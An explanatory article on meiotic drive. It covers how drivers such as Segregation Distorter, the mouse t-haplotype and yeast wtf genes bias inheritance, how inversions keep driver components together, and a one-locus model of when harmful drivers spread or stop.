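# Meiotic drive, fair meiosis and the parliament of genes

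## Fair inheritance and the genes that break it

Meiotic drive is the biased transmission of one version of a gene to more than half of an organism's working eggs, sperm or offspring. In organisms that reproduce sexually, a parent carries two copies of each gene, and each copy normally reaches half of the offspring. This rule is called Mendel's first law, or the law of segregation. A driver, the gene version or chromosome that gains from the bias, breaks this rule and can become common even while it reduces the health or fertility of its carriers. Presgraves, Dawe and colleagues (2026), in *The evolutionary genomics of meiotic drive*, report that geneticists have found drivers in virtually every major group of complex organisms studied in the laboratory: plants, fungi, insects, fish and mammals.

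Drivers can spread by breaking Mendel's law, so it is not obvious why most genes still follow it. In 1971 the biologist Egbert Leigh proposed that the rest of the genome (an organism's complete set of DNA) keeps inheritance fair, and he likened the genome to a parliament. His argument depends on which genes are inherited together, and therefore on how organisms make eggs and sperm.

### Meiosis and Mendel's first law

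Genes lie along chromosomes, which are long molecules of DNA. Each gene has a fixed position, called its locus. The DNA at a locus can differ between individuals, and the different versions are called alleles. Diploid organisms such as humans carry two sets of chromosomes, one from each parent, so they have two alleles at each locus (Zanders 2022, *What can we learn from selfish loci that break Mendel's law?*). An organism with two different alleles at a locus is a heterozygote there. Fairness is only an issue in heterozygotes, because a parent with two identical alleles passes on the same allele whichever copy goes into the egg.

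Eggs and sperm, called gametes, carry a single set of chromosomes, and fertilization restores the double set. Meiosis halves the number of chromosomes. It begins with a cell that has copied every chromosome once. The two copies, called sister chromatids, stay joined at the centromere, where the cell's machinery for moving chromosomes attaches. Each chromosome from the mother then pairs with the matching chromosome from the father, and the two exchange segments, which is called crossing-over. The cell then divides twice. The first division separates the maternal chromosome from the paternal one in each pair, and the second, as *Mechanisms, Machinery, and Dynamics of Chromosome Segregation in Zea mays* describes, separates the sister chromatids. This produces four cells, each with a single set of chromosomes.

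In a heterozygote with alleles A and a at one locus, the cell holds two copies of each allele after copying. The divisions only distribute these copies, so two of the four final cells carry A and two carry a. Crossing-over does not change these numbers, but Haig (2010) points out in *Games in Tetrads* that the two alleles separate at the first or second division depending on where crossovers occurred between the locus and the centromere.

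In males, all four cells normally develop into sperm, so half of the sperm carry A. In females, only one of the four becomes an egg, and the other three become polar bodies, small cells that take no further part in reproduction. Each egg has an even chance of carrying A, provided that nothing about A affects which cell becomes the egg.

Sandler and Novitski's *Meiotic drive as an evolutionary force* (1957) starts from the point that the constancy of allele frequencies from one generation to the next depends on heterozygotes producing the two kinds of gamete equally. If they do, inheritance by itself makes no allele more common or rarer. Apart from accidents of survival, an allele can then become more common only through its effects on how well organisms survive and reproduce. American Scientist's *Tracking Down a Cheating Gene* (2000) describes fair meiosis as giving competing genes equal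 representation in the gametes, which exposes them equally to natural selection.

### Linked and unlinked loci

Mendel's first law concerns one locus at a time. With two loci, we can also ask which alleles are inherited together. An organism might receive a chromosome carrying A and B from its mother and the matching chromosome, carrying a and b, from its father. Some of its gametes will carry a parental combination, AB or ab, while others will carry a new one, Ab or aB, because a crossover occurred between the two loci. This reshuffling is called recombination, and the share of gametes with a new combination is the recombination fraction, r.

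If the two loci sit side by side, crossovers between them are rare and r is close to 0. If they lie far apart on a long chromosome, r approaches 1/2. It is exactly 1/2 when they lie on different chromosomes, because each pair of chromosomes separates without regard to the others. Geneticists call loci with r below 1/2 linked, and loci with r equal to 1/2 unlinked. Among 100 gametes from the organism above, the expected numbers are these:

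| Recombination fraction | AB | ab | Ab | aB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r = 0 (always together) | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| r = 0.1 (linked) | 45 | 45 | 5 | 5 |
| r = 1/2 (unlinked) | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |

In every row, A and B each reach 50 gametes. As long as meiosis is fair, linkage affects which alleles are inherited together but not the share of gametes each allele reaches. Once one of the two loci carries a driver, linkage also strongly affects the shares of the alleles at the other locus.

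### Three forms of drive

A driver can exceed its half share in three main ways, and they follow from what happens to the four products of meiosis.

In males, where all four cells produced by meiosis should become sperm, a driver gains by disabling the sperm that lack it. The fruit fly *Drosophila simulans* has such a gene, *Distorter on the X*, on its X chromosome. It disrupts the development of sperm that carry the Y chromosome, which would produce sons, and Presgraves and colleagues report broods that are more than 80 per cent female. The two most thoroughly studied drivers, Segregation Distorter in another fruit fly and the t-haplotype in house mice, also act against rival sperm.

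Fungi offer a second opportunity for drive, because many of them package the products of meiosis as spores, each of which can grow into a new fungus. The *Spok* genes of the fungus *Podospora* produce a toxin that spreads to all the developing spores in a sac and an antidote that stays inside the spores that carry the gene, so spores without *Spok* die. Under the microscope, an affected sac has two spores instead of four. Many sperm killers work similarly. *Genetic and environmental influences on the distributions of three chromosomal drive haplotypes*, a study of maize, describes interference with male gametes as the more common class of drive, often involving a toxin that kills sperm or pollen that have not inherited the antidote.

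In the third form, a driver biases its own movement during female meiosis so that it ends up in the egg more often than in a polar body. This raises its share of the offspring without killing anything. An abnormal version of chromosome 10 in maize does this, and reaches roughly 70 to 83 per cent of offspring when the female parent carries one copy.

These forms cover most of the well-studied cases, but some drivers act after fertilisation. In the nematode worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a mother deposits a toxin in her eggs, and only embryos that inherit the linked antidote gene survive. Zanders describes how biologists first classified the antidote gene, *pha-1*, as essential for development because worms without it died, when in fact the worms needed it only because of the toxin.

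### How a driver can spread while it harms its carriers

Drivers usually harm the organism that carries them. Some destroy potential offspring by killing gametes or embryos, and others sit on stretches of chromosome that have accumulated harmful mutations. Drivers can spread despite this harm.

If an ordinary organism leaves 100 offspring, each of its two alleles at a locus reaches 50 of them. Suppose a rare driver gets into 90 per cent of its carrier's gametes but cuts the carrier's offspring to 80. The driver then reaches 72 offspring, and the other allele reaches only 8. Since an ordinary allele in a healthy organism reaches only 50, the driver becomes more common even though each carrier loses a fifth of its offspring.

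If the bias works in only one sex, as with a sperm killer, the gain is smaller. Carriers of the other sex pass the driver to 40 of their 80 offspring, so the average across the sexes is 56, which is still more than 50. The calculation also assumes that the surviving sperm fertilise the eggs that the dead ones would have reached. If the spores destroyed by a spore killer are not replaced, the killer leaves no extra copies of itself and gains only the weaker advantage of having fewer competitors.

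An allele can spread by drive through a population even if it increases the population's death rate. Leigh (1977), in *How does selection reconcile individual advantage with the good of the group?*, used this case as an example of conflict between individual and group advantage. Such spread requires sexual mixing, however. Ågren and Clark (2018), in *Selfish genetic elements*, explain that when organisms reproduce without sex, or mostly by self-fertilisation, a harmful element has little access to new genetic lineages, so healthier lineages out-compete the one that carries it.

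We can use the same numbers to calculate how a driver affects other genes in the same organism. Let A be the driver and B an allele with no effect of its own that started on the same chromosome. If r is 0.1, B reaches about 66 of the 80 offspring, because it is usually inherited with A. If B is unlinked, it gains nothing from the bias and reaches 40 offspring, ten fewer than the 50 it would have reached in an organism without the driver.

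### From maize kernels to a parliament of genes

In 1928 the Russian geneticist Sergey Gershenson described an early case of drive, an X chromosome in the fly *Drosophila obscura* that caused males to father an excess of daughters. He noted that such a bias could lead a population to extinction.

The geneticist Marcus Rhoades came across the maize case while studying an abnormal chromosome 10 from maize of the south-western United States. He wanted to know how often recombination occurred between the end of that chromosome and a nearby gene, R, which controls kernel colour. Birchler (2016) recounts in *Marcus Rhoades on preferential segregation in maize* that the abnormal chromosome carried the allele for colourless kernels. Rhoades crossed plants carrying it with plants that had the allele for red kernels, then bred from the offspring. He expected an even mix of colours, but about two-thirds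 of the kernels were colourless.

The colour allele was favoured only because it was on the abnormal chromosome. In a few offspring, recombination had moved the red allele onto that chromosome, and in further crosses from those plants red became the favoured colour. Rhoades (1942), in *Preferential segregation in maize*, put recombination between R and the extra piece of chromosome at 1 to 2 per cent, which is very close linkage. He also found that more than 70 per cent of the ovules (the structures that contain the eggs) received the abnormal chromosome. He ruled out the death of ovules with the normal chromosome as the cause, so the bias arose in meiosis.

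Three years later the Swedish botanist Gunnar Östergren argued that many B chromosomes, extra chromosomes that some plants carry beyond the normal set, are parasitic. They often do nothing for the plant, and Östergren argued that they don't have to: "They need only be useful to themselves." According to Ågren and Clark, this was the earliest clear statement that a chromosome can spread without helping the organism that carries it.

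Sandler and Novitski proposed the term "meiotic drive" in 1957 for cases in which the mechanics of the meiotic divisions alter allele frequencies. They distinguished it from competition between gametes, which they regarded as ordinary selection because its outcome depends on the genes the gametes contain. The review *Mechanisms of meiotic drive* (1970) extended the term to biases that are not strictly meiotic but have the same effect on populations, and most geneticists now use it that way. The 1957 definition would exclude most sperm killers and spore killers.

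It is still hard to judge how common drive is. Early researchers found the drivers that happened to distort something visible, such as kernel colour or the sex ratio. Presgraves and colleagues note that a driver may escape notice because it is weak, sits on a chromosome with no visible marker, is already carried by every member of the population, or is suppressed by another gene. The scarcity of visible drive is therefore weak evidence that drive is rare, and is compatible with many drivers being suppressed.

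*Adaptation is maintained by the parliament of genes* (Scott and West, 2019) restates Leigh's claim about that suppression. On this account, a gene that spreads at the organism's expense reduces the fitness of most of the organism's other genes, so selection favors suppressors among them, and because those genes are far more numerous, suppression is likely to evolve. The unlinked allele that reached 40 offspring instead of 50 is one of those genes. In a companion post, Scott and West trace the parliament metaphor to Leigh's 1971 book *Adaptation and Diversity*. The claim can be tested by checking whether selection on such alleles is strong enough to produce suppressors, and whether real populations contain drivers that no suppressor has stopped.

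## How Segregation Distorter and the t-haplotype bias inheritance

How many of a driver's neighbours on the chromosome share its gain depends on how the driver works. Segregation Distorter in the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster* and the t-haplotype in the house mouse each consist of several parts that bias inheritance only in combination. In each case a long block of chromosome keeps those parts together. (A haplotype is a stretch of chromosome that offspring inherit as a block.)

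### A killer gene and its target in the fruit fly

Segregation Distorter (SD) is a variant of the fly's second chromosome. Biologists first described it in 1959, after finding that males passed on some second chromosomes far more often than Mendel's first law predicts. Herbette, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Distinct spermiogenic phenotypes underlie sperm elimination*, report that males with one SD chromosome and one ordinary second chromosome pass SD to 95 to 100 per cent of their offspring. They tested four such pairings, counting 705 to 1,214 offspring for each, and at least 99.8 per cent of the offspring inherited SD in all four.

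The killer gene is a faulty copy of *RanGAP*, which encodes an enzyme that helps move proteins and some RNAs into the nucleus, the compartment that holds the chromosomes. On SD chromosomes, a duplication of about 5,000 DNA letters left a second copy, missing its end, beside the first. The protein from this copy, Sd-RanGAP, is 234 amino acids shorter than the normal enzyme. According to *Functional Significance of Satellite DNAs*, the missing piece includes the signal cells use to export the protein from the nucleus. The shortened protein still works as an enzyme, but some of it accumulates inside the nucleus, whereas the normal enzyme stays mostly outside.

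Expressing the shortened protein is enough to produce drive against a sensitive chromosome, according to the same article. In *Disruption of small RNAs and mechanistic variation in Segregation Distorter*, Edvalson, Wei and colleagues (2026) used the gene-editing tool CRISPR to delete the shortened copy of the gene from an SD chromosome called SD-Mad, leaving the rest of the chromosome intact. Transmission fell from nearly 100 per cent to 54 per cent.

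A chromosome's vulnerability to SD depends on *Responder*, a stretch of satellite DNA, which is a short sequence repeated many times in a row. *Responder* lies near the centromere on the right arm of the second chromosome, and the killer gene lies on the left arm. The repeated sequence is about 120 DNA letters long. Chromosomes with fewer than about 100 copies of it are immune, those with roughly 300 to 1,500 are sensitive, and those with more than about 2,000 are extremely sensitive. SD chromosomes have only about 20 copies, so the killer does not harm the sperm that carry it.

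Researchers first linked copy number to sensitivity by comparing natural chromosomes, which differ in many other ways. Edvalson and colleagues later tested the link more directly, using flies in which CRISPR had removed about half of the *Responder* block from a sensitive chromosome. SD-Mad passed to about 98 per cent of offspring when paired with the full block and about 85 per cent when paired with the shortened one.

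Besides the killer and an immune *Responder*, SD chromosomes carry enhancers, genetic elements that strengthen the bias. Crosses have revealed at least three, but no one has yet identified the DNA behind any of them. The clearest evidence that some SD chromosomes need an enhancer comes from Navarro-Dominguez, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *Epistatic selection on a selfish Segregation Distorter supergene*. They studied SD-Mal, the most common SD variant in Africa, which has a large rearranged region on the right arm. They bred flies in which recombination had separated the killer from that region, then measured transmission, correcting for differences in survival. Chromosomes with both parts reached 96 to 98 per cent of offspring, while those with the killer alone reached 51 per cent. Those with the rearranged region alone reached 55 per cent, which was not significantly different from half.

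At least one essential component must therefore lie in or very near the rearranged region. Navarro-Dominguez and colleagues narrowed its position to within 100,000 DNA letters of the region, but its identity is unknown. Their result is hard to reconcile with the claim that the killer protein alone is sufficient. Whether the protein is sufficient may depend on how much of it a fly makes, or on which enhancers the fly already carries.

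### What happens to the rival sperm

In a fly's testis, 16 cells enter meiosis together and produce 64 immature sperm, which remain connected by bridges. As they mature, they replace most of their histones, the proteins that package DNA in other cells, with protamines, which pack the DNA more tightly. In SD males this exchange goes wrong in sperm that carry a sensitive *Responder*.

Herbette and colleagues watched the process by fluorescently labelling one of the protamines. In males whose ordinary chromosome had a very large *Responder* block, about half the sperm nuclei took up less protamine and later became misshapen. The testis eliminated these cells at the stage when each sperm acquires its own membrane. A DNA probe confirmed that the misshapen nuclei carried the large block.

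In a second kind of male, with a different ordinary chromosome and a different SD variant, many rival sperm took up protamine almost normally. Their nuclei were still abnormally compact, and some of these sperm matured and reached the organ that stores sperm. Yet 99.8 per cent of these males' offspring inherited SD, compared with 100 per cent for the first kind, so rival sperm can fail in at least two ways with almost the same outcome. Herbette and colleagues suggest that very large *Responder* blocks cause enough damage to trigger a quality check that destroys the cell, but their experiments did not demonstrate this.

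How the misplaced enzyme leads to damaged sperm is still uncertain. The first paper on SD proposed that the SD chromosome broke its partner during meiosis and that the broken ends then fused and disabled the cell. According to *Chk2 and P53 Regulate the Transmission of Healed Chromosomes*, researchers discounted this idea when microscopy did not confirm it.

Gingell and McLean (2020) later argued, in *A Protamine Knockdown Mimics the Function of Sd in Drosophila melanogaster*, that the misplaced enzyme traps its partner protein, Ran, inside the nucleus and so disrupts the import of other proteins, including the protamines. They found that reducing the production of a protamine mimics the effect of the killer gene. A shortage of protamine is therefore a plausible cause of the damage, but it does not by itself explain why the number of *Responder* repeats matters.

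Edvalson and colleagues looked for the connection in RNA. Cells copy *Responder* into RNA and cut much of it into small pieces. Small RNAs of this kind help control how cells package repetitive DNA. The testes of SD-Mad males contained only about half as much small RNA from *Responder* as those of matched males without drive. The team then inserted three extra *Responder* units into a part of the genome that produces many small RNAs. This increased *Responder* RNA, and SD-Mad's transmission fell significantly.

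The same insertion had no effect on a second variant, SD-5, which did not reduce *Responder* RNA in a comparable background. The two variants share the killer gene but differ in the rest of the chromosome, so they probably harm rival sperm by partly different routes. For SD-Mad, the experiments show that *Responder* RNA affects the outcome, but the idea that a shortage of it prevents the repeats from being repackaged is still a hypothesis. The timing is also puzzling, because experiments in which flies were shifted between temperatures showed that the critical period is before or during meiosis, well before any damage is visible.

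Despite its strong bias, SD is rare. Presgraves, Gérard and colleagues (2009), in *Large-Scale Selective Sweep among Segregation Distorter Chromosomes in African Populations*, put its frequency at 1 to 5 per cent in most wild populations worldwide. They found similarly low levels in sub-Saharan Africa, where the species originated. Several factors probably keep SD rare. Killing sperm impairs male fertility, and most SD-Mal chromosomes kill flies that inherit two copies. Navarro-Dominguez and colleagues also cite immune *Responder* alleles and unlinked suppressors.

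### Damage and rescue in the mouse

The t-haplotype is a variant of roughly the first half of mouse chromosome 17, about 40 million DNA letters long. Swanepoel, Wang and colleagues report in *Acquisition of ampliconic sequences marks a selfish mouse t-haplotype* that males with one copy pass it to as many as 99 per cent of their offspring. Biologists group it with the sperm killers, but the sperm without it survive, and semen from these males contains equal numbers of both kinds. *Bypassing Mendel's First Law* describes how the sperm without the haplotype beat their tails vigorously but make little forward progress, so the sperm that carry it are more likely to reach the egg.

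The haplotype carries several distorter genes that impair sperm swimming, and their effects add up. Presgraves and colleagues count at least four. The haplotype also carries a single responder gene, whose product protects sperm from this harm. *Responder* in the fly has a similar name but a different role, as it is the sequence that makes a chromosome a target.

All the sperm receive the harmful products because the distorters are active early in sperm development, before meiosis has separated the chromosomes, and because immature sperm exchange RNA and proteins through the bridges between them. *RAC1 controls progressive movement and competitiveness of mammalian spermatozoa* presents a model in which the distorters strengthen the signalling pathway that activates SMOK, an enzyme that sperm need for swimming forward, and weaken the pathway that inhibits it, so the sperm lose their ability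 to swim straight ahead.

The responder gene produces an altered form of SMOK that counteracts the disturbed signal. Sperm make this protein late in their development, and it stays in the cells that made it, so only sperm with the t-haplotype are protected. *The Nucleoside Diphosphate Kinase Gene Nme3 Acts as Quantitative Trait Locus* notes that these sperm perform no better than sperm from males without the haplotype. The haplotype's advantage thus comes entirely from harm to the other sperm in the same male.

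Much of the evidence for this division of labour comes from mice in which rare crossovers have broken the haplotype into pieces. *Two isoforms of the RAC-specific guanine nucleotide exchange factor TIAM2 act oppositely* describes how geneticists used these mice to separate the factors. Only males with both the distorters and the responder preferentially passed on the t-bearing chromosome. Drug experiments also support the signalling model. A compound that inhibits RAC1, one of the proteins in the activating pathway, restored forward swimming in the impaired sperm, and at the right dose it made the two kinds of sperm equal. The components labelled X and Y in the model's diagram are still unidentified.

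Geneticists also haven't explained the whole bias. Swanepoel and colleagues made the first targeted deletion in a t-haplotype, removing about 1.8 million DNA letters that included a family of candidate distorter genes. Transmission fell by only about 3 per cent, so these genes contribute to the bias, but most of it remains without them.

Depending on the variants, mice with two t-haplotypes either die as embryos or survive, with the males sterile. *Battle of the Sex Chromosomes*, a study of a similar conflict between the mouse X and Y, attributes the sterility to dose, with one copy of the distorters biasing inheritance and lowering fertility and two copies making males sterile. This fits the finding that the responder only partially restores swimming, since it would then be unlikely to offset a double dose. Presgraves and colleagues also point to recessive mutations that the haplotype has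 accumulated, which do harm only in two copies. These mutations kill the embryos and may contribute to the sterility. About 10 per cent of wild mice carry a t-haplotype.

### What happens when the parts separate

SD shows more simply why the parts must stay together. Suppose crossing-over in a female separates the killer gene from the immune *Responder*. This produces two new chromosomes, one with the killer and a sensitive *Responder*, and one with the immune *Responder* but no killer. The table shows what each chromosome does in a male whose other second chromosome is ordinary, ignoring the enhancers and assuming the killer always works.

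| Chromosome | Killer gene | *Responder* | Result in the male |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | No | Sensitive | Each chromosome reaches half of the offspring |
| Intact SD | Yes | Immune | SD reaches nearly all of the offspring |
| Recombinant with the killer | Yes | Sensitive | Both kinds of sperm fail, and the male is nearly sterile |
| Recombinant without the killer | No | Immune | Each chromosome reaches half of the offspring |

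The result in the third row occurs because the killer's protein can damage any sensitive chromosome in the testis, including the one that encodes it. In this male every sperm carries a sensitive *Responder*, so none is protected. If his other chromosome were immune, he would be fertile, but the surviving sperm would be the ones without the killer. Navarro-Dominguez and colleagues call a chromosome that carries both the killer and a sensitive *Responder* a "suicide" haplotype.

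SD biases inheritance only in males, so a female with 100 offspring passes either of her second chromosomes to about 50. A male with 100 offspring passes an intact SD chromosome to nearly all of them, an ordinary chromosome to 50 when it is paired with another ordinary one, and the recombinant with the killer to almost none. The average over the two sexes is about 75 for intact SD, 50 for the ordinary chromosome and 25 for the recombinant. The killer gene therefore becomes more common on intact SD chromosomes and quickly disappears on recombinants.

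The recombinant without the killer causes SD a different problem. It has no advantage when paired with an ordinary chromosome, but in a male with SD it survives and is passed to the usual half of his offspring. Recombination can therefore introduce immunity to SD into the rest of the population. Losing an enhancer is less drastic because the killer may simply stop driving, as the SD-Mal experiments showed.

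The t-haplotype has the same problem. A chromosome that kept the distorters but lost the responder would impair all of a male's sperm, including those that carry it, while one that kept only the responder would gain nothing unless the distorters were on the other chromosome. In both species, a change that reduces crossing-over between the parts will spread along with the driver, because fewer copies of the driver are then split up in these ways.

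### How inversions hold the block together

An inversion is a segment of chromosome that has broken out and rejoined in reverse order. Suppose six genes lie in the order ABCDEF on an ordinary chromosome, and the middle segment has flipped on another, giving AEDCBF. In an organism with one of each, the two chromosomes can line up gene by gene only if one of them forms a loop. A single crossover between C and D then produces one chromosome that reads ABCDEA and another that reads FBCDEF. The first has two copies of A and lacks F, while the second has two of F and lacks A.

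Gametes or embryos with such chromosomes usually fail, so most surviving offspring inherit the inverted segment whole or not at all. Inversions can also prevent crossovers by making it harder for chromosomes to pair. Two chromosomes with the same inversion still pair normally and can recombine.

The killer gene and *Responder* lie on either side of the centromere, where crossovers are already rare, and some SD chromosomes have an inversion that spans it. SD-Mal has two overlapping inversions that cover about 40 per cent of the right arm. Navarro-Dominguez and colleagues used visible genetic markers to measure the inversions' effect on recombination over one stretch of that arm. They found that 372 of 1,716 offspring of control flies were recombinant, compared with 32 of 1,820 offspring of flies with SD-Mal. They speculate that the older inversion probably captured an enhancer as well as reducing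 recombination.

Crossovers still happen regularly between the killer gene and the inversions, so the two are not always inherited together. Even so, they occur together in wild flies far more often than expected by chance, a pattern geneticists call linkage disequilibrium. Among 204 chromosomes from Zambia, three had both the killer gene and the inversions, three had only the killer gene, and none had only the inversions.

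Navarro-Dominguez and colleagues calculated that recombination alone would halve this association in about 28 generations, or less than three years. They concluded that selection favours the complete combination strongly enough to maintain it. Only six chromosomes in the sample carry any part of SD, but the association is very unlikely to be due to chance, and the laboratory tests independently show why chromosomes with only the killer would do badly.

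In the mouse, older studies inferred four inversions from the pattern of rare crossovers. Swanepoel and colleagues found a fifth inversion by assembling the DNA sequence of a complete t-haplotype from embryonic stem cells with two copies, which avoided the need for living mice. The inversions leave only about one crossover per 500 to 1,000 offspring. Two of the five arose in the lineage of the ordinary chromosome rather than the t-haplotype, but they still block crossing-over, which fails whenever the two chromosomes differ in orientation. From comparisons with related mouse species, Swanepoel and colleagues infer that the system began about three million years ago, when the oldest inversion became linked to gene families that include a known distorter and the responder.

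### Why the locked region decays

In an ordinary part of the genome, recombination can separate a harmful mutation from its neighbours, so selection can remove it without removing them. Inside a locked block, the mutation stays with the driver and spreads with it if the driver's gain exceeds the harm. Useful mutations that arise on different copies of the block also cannot easily come together.

The decay is worse when a driver is rare, because most copies then sit opposite an ordinary chromosome, whose working genes hide the effects of recessive mutations. A block can therefore carry a lethal mutation for a long time. Two copies with the same lethal mutation never occur together in a living adult, so they can no longer exchange DNA.

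The genome sequences match these expectations. SD-Mal chromosomes have accumulated lethal mutations, an excess of protein changes, and extra transposable elements, which are DNA sequences that copy themselves to new places in the genome. The t-haplotype that Swanepoel and colleagues sequenced has about 11.7 million more letters of repetitive DNA than the ordinary version. It has also lost 3.8 million letters of the ordinary version's unique sequence, or changed them too much to match. Some of the extra DNA probably helps the driver, because it includes many copies of genes that are active in developing sperm, among them the families of a known distorter and the responder.

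SD-Mal chromosomes do not inevitably decay. A fly can carry two with different lethal mutations, because each supplies the working gene that the other lacks, and the two can then recombine. Gene conversion can also copy short segments into them from ordinary chromosomes without a full crossover. Presgraves and colleagues point out that when a carrier does badly, it is difficult to know how much harm the driver causes and how much comes from mutations locked in with it.

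This uncertainty also affects how biologists explain the turnover of SD variants. Two long-term studies found that one variant can replace another in a population within 30 years, and in at least one of the studies the overall frequency of SD barely changed. Navarro-Dominguez and colleagues suggest that the decay of older variants may explain the replacement. Edvalson and colleagues suggest that new variants spread because they acquired modifiers that help them escape suppression. Neither group has tested its explanation directly, and both could be right.

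### Poison and antidote in a single gene

Killer drivers have evolved many times, usually independently, but *Functional constraints of wtf killer meiotic drivers* observes that they fall into a small number of designs. In a killer-and-target system such as SD, the killer harms sperm that have a particular feature, and sperm without it survive. In a poison-and-antidote system such as the *Spok* genes, the poison threatens every gamete, and only the antidote protects against it. The t-haplotype belongs to the second group, even though its poison and antidote come from separate genes.

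Some *wtf* genes of fission yeast encode both a poison and its antidote. Nuckolls, Bravo Núñez and colleagues (2017), in *wtf genes are prolific dual poison-antidote meiotic drivers*, showed that when a parent has one copy of *wtf4*, the gene kills the spores that do not inherit it. The cell starts reading the gene at two different points, producing a short protein that acts as the poison and a longer one that acts as the antidote. *Veni, vidi, vici* explains that the team established this by making altered versions of the gene that separated the two functions. As with *Spok*, only the spores that inherit the gene have the antidote, which moves the poison into the vacuole, a storage compartment where it does no harm.

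This design largely removes the problem of suicidal recombinants, because a crossover between two genes cannot separate functions that belong to one. The driver also does not need its original neighbouring genes. *The wtf meiotic driver gene family has unexpectedly persisted* reports that researchers deleted *wtf25* from its normal place in a related yeast and inserted it elsewhere in the genome, where it drove about as strongly as before. A *wtf* gene therefore does not need an inversion, and far fewer neighbouring genes benefit from its drive than in SD or the t-haplotype.

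The two designs also differ in how a rival chromosome can become resistant. A chromosome can become resistant to SD by losing most of its *Responder* repeats, which requires only a deletion. Resistance to a *wtf* gene requires a matching antidote, and some fission yeast genes make only an antidote. These genes descend from complete *wtf* genes that once made both the poison and the antidote.

Large *Responder* blocks remain abundant in natural populations of flies, even though deleting them looks like the easier route to resistance. Edvalson and colleagues cite some evidence that large blocks benefit their carriers, which would make losing them harmful. In *Pervasive suppressors halt the spread of selfish Segregation Distorter*, Chang, Handler and colleagues (2025) surveyed 90 fly strains and found that resistance came mainly from suppressors, not from the loss of *Responder*.

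## Why a harmful driver spreads and where it stops

A driver gains only in parents that carry one copy of it. As it becomes common, more of its copies are in parents that carry two, so any harm that appears only in those parents affects the driver more often and can stop it from spreading further. A single-locus model shows how large the harm must be to do this.

### The one-locus model

Let D be the driver and d the ordinary allele, and let p be the share of D among the alleles in newly fertilised eggs. If individuals mate at random, a share p² of the eggs are DD, 2p(1 − p) are Dd and (1 − p)² are dd. In *Mendel's First Law*, Veller (2022) uses a version of the model in which dd and Dd individuals have a relative reproductive success of 1 and DD individuals have 1 − s. The fitness reduction s is 0.1 if two copies of the driver reduce an individual's number of offspring by a tenth. A Dd parent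 puts D into a fraction (1 + δ)/2 of its gametes, where δ is the drive strength. Meiosis is fair when δ is 0, and every gamete carries the driver when δ is 1.

DD parents make up p² of the population and contribute p²(1 − s) to the next generation's supply of D. Dd parents contribute 2p(1 − p) × (1 + δ)/2, or p(1 − p)(1 + δ). Only DD parents lose offspring, so the total from all parents is 1 − p²s. The driver's frequency in the next generation, p′, is its own contribution divided by that total:

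p′ = [p²(1 − s) + p(1 − p)(1 + δ)] / (1 − p²s)

Subtracting p from both sides gives the change in one generation:

p′ − p = p(1 − p)(δ − ps) / (1 − p²s)

Everything here except δ − ps is positive while both alleles are present, so the driver rises when δ − ps is positive and falls when it is negative. The gain from the bias is δ, and ps is the harm of having two copies, s, multiplied by the chance p that a copy of D is paired with another D.

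### Drivers that nothing stops

If the driver has no cost, the equation reduces to p′ = p + δp(1 − p). Suppose such a driver starts at 1 per cent of the population and has δ = 0.9, so it reaches 95 per cent of the gametes of a Dd parent.

| Generation | Driver frequency (%) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 1.9 |
| 2 | 3.6 |
| 3 | 6.7 |
| 4 | 12.2 |
| 5 | 21.9 |
| 6 | 37.3 |
| 7 | 58.4 |
| 10 | 99.2 |

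The driver's frequency nearly doubles each generation while it is rare, and it passes one half in the seventh generation. The yeast gene *wtf4* is a slightly stronger driver. *Diverse mating phenotypes impact the spread of wtf meiotic drivers* uses a measured transmission of 98 per cent for it, which corresponds to δ = 0.96.

If s is smaller than δ, the driver spreads to the whole population despite its cost, because δ − ps stays positive up to p = 1. This complete replacement of the ordinary allele is called fixation. With δ = 0.3 and s = 0.2, it leaves every individual with a fifth fewer offspring than before. The bias can then no longer be seen, because no Dd parents remain. Breeders could uncover the driver only by crossing these organisms with others that lack it.

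Manser, Lindholm and colleagues (2011), in *Polyandry and the Decrease of a Selfish Genetic Element*, suggest that nearly all known drivers are harmful because harmless ones would fix too quickly for anyone to notice them. Veller quotes Graham Bell's more radical suggestion from 1982 that most genomes might be full of alleles that distort inheritance, and that the usual even ratios would arise because matching chromosomes carry nearly balanced sets of them. Even ratios within one population cannot rule this out.

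### When the cost stops the driver

If δ is smaller than s, the driver's frequency stops changing at p = δ/s, before the driver fixes. Veller credits this result to a 1953 paper by Timothy Prout. The driver becomes more common below δ/s and rarer above it, so the population returns to that point after a disturbance. *Ancient gene drives* explains that selection against the driver grows stronger as it spreads, because a growing share of its copies are in individuals that carry two.

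When the driver settles at p = δ/s, the average reproductive success, 1 − p²s, is 1 − δ²/s. If δ = 0.05 and s = 0.1, 52.5 per cent of a Dd parent's gametes carry the driver, which settles at p = 0.5. A quarter of newly fertilised eggs are then DD and have a tenth less reproductive success, so the population average is 0.975.

A more harmful driver of the same strength does less damage to the population. If δ is still 0.05 but two copies are lethal (s = 1), the driver settles at a frequency of 5 per cent and average fitness is 0.9975. If s is just under 0.05, the driver fixes and average fitness falls to about 0.95, a loss roughly 20 times as large. The loss is larger because everyone eventually carries two copies of the milder driver, even though each carrier loses little.

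The model assumes that a single copy does no harm, which is reasonable for some drivers but not all. In a fly species with a driving X chromosome, *Novel stressors and trait variation determine X-linked meiotic drive frequency* found that females with two copies died at higher rates and had fewer offspring. Females with one copy survived as well as females without the driver and had considerably more offspring. But males have only one X, and those with the driver died at higher rates.

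*Evolutionary robustness of killer meiotic drives* allows for harm in single-copy carriers by reducing their fitness by hs, where h runs from 0 (no harm from one copy) to 1 (as much harm as from two). A rare driver is almost always in such carriers, so it can spread only if (1 + δ)(1 − hs) is greater than 1. If δ is 0.5 and carriers lose 40 per cent of their offspring whether they have one copy or two, the product is 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, and a rare driver dies out. But if the same driver made up more than a quarter of the alleles at its locus, it would spread to fixation, because many ordinary alleles would then also be in harmed carriers, where they are passed on less often than the driver. Harm to single-copy carriers can therefore keep out a driver that it could not remove once common.

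Inbreeding also limits a driver's spread. The yeast study includes an inbreeding coefficient, F, which measures how far mating between relatives reduces the number of individuals with two different alleles. Inbreeding gives the driver fewer opportunities to gain and brings its copies together in the same individuals while it is still rare. Adding F to the model with recessive costs changes the resting point from δ/s to δ/s − F/(1 − F). For the driver with δ = 0.05 and s = 0.1, an F of 0.2 lowers the resting point from 50 to 25 per cent, and an F of one third prevents the driver from spreading at all.

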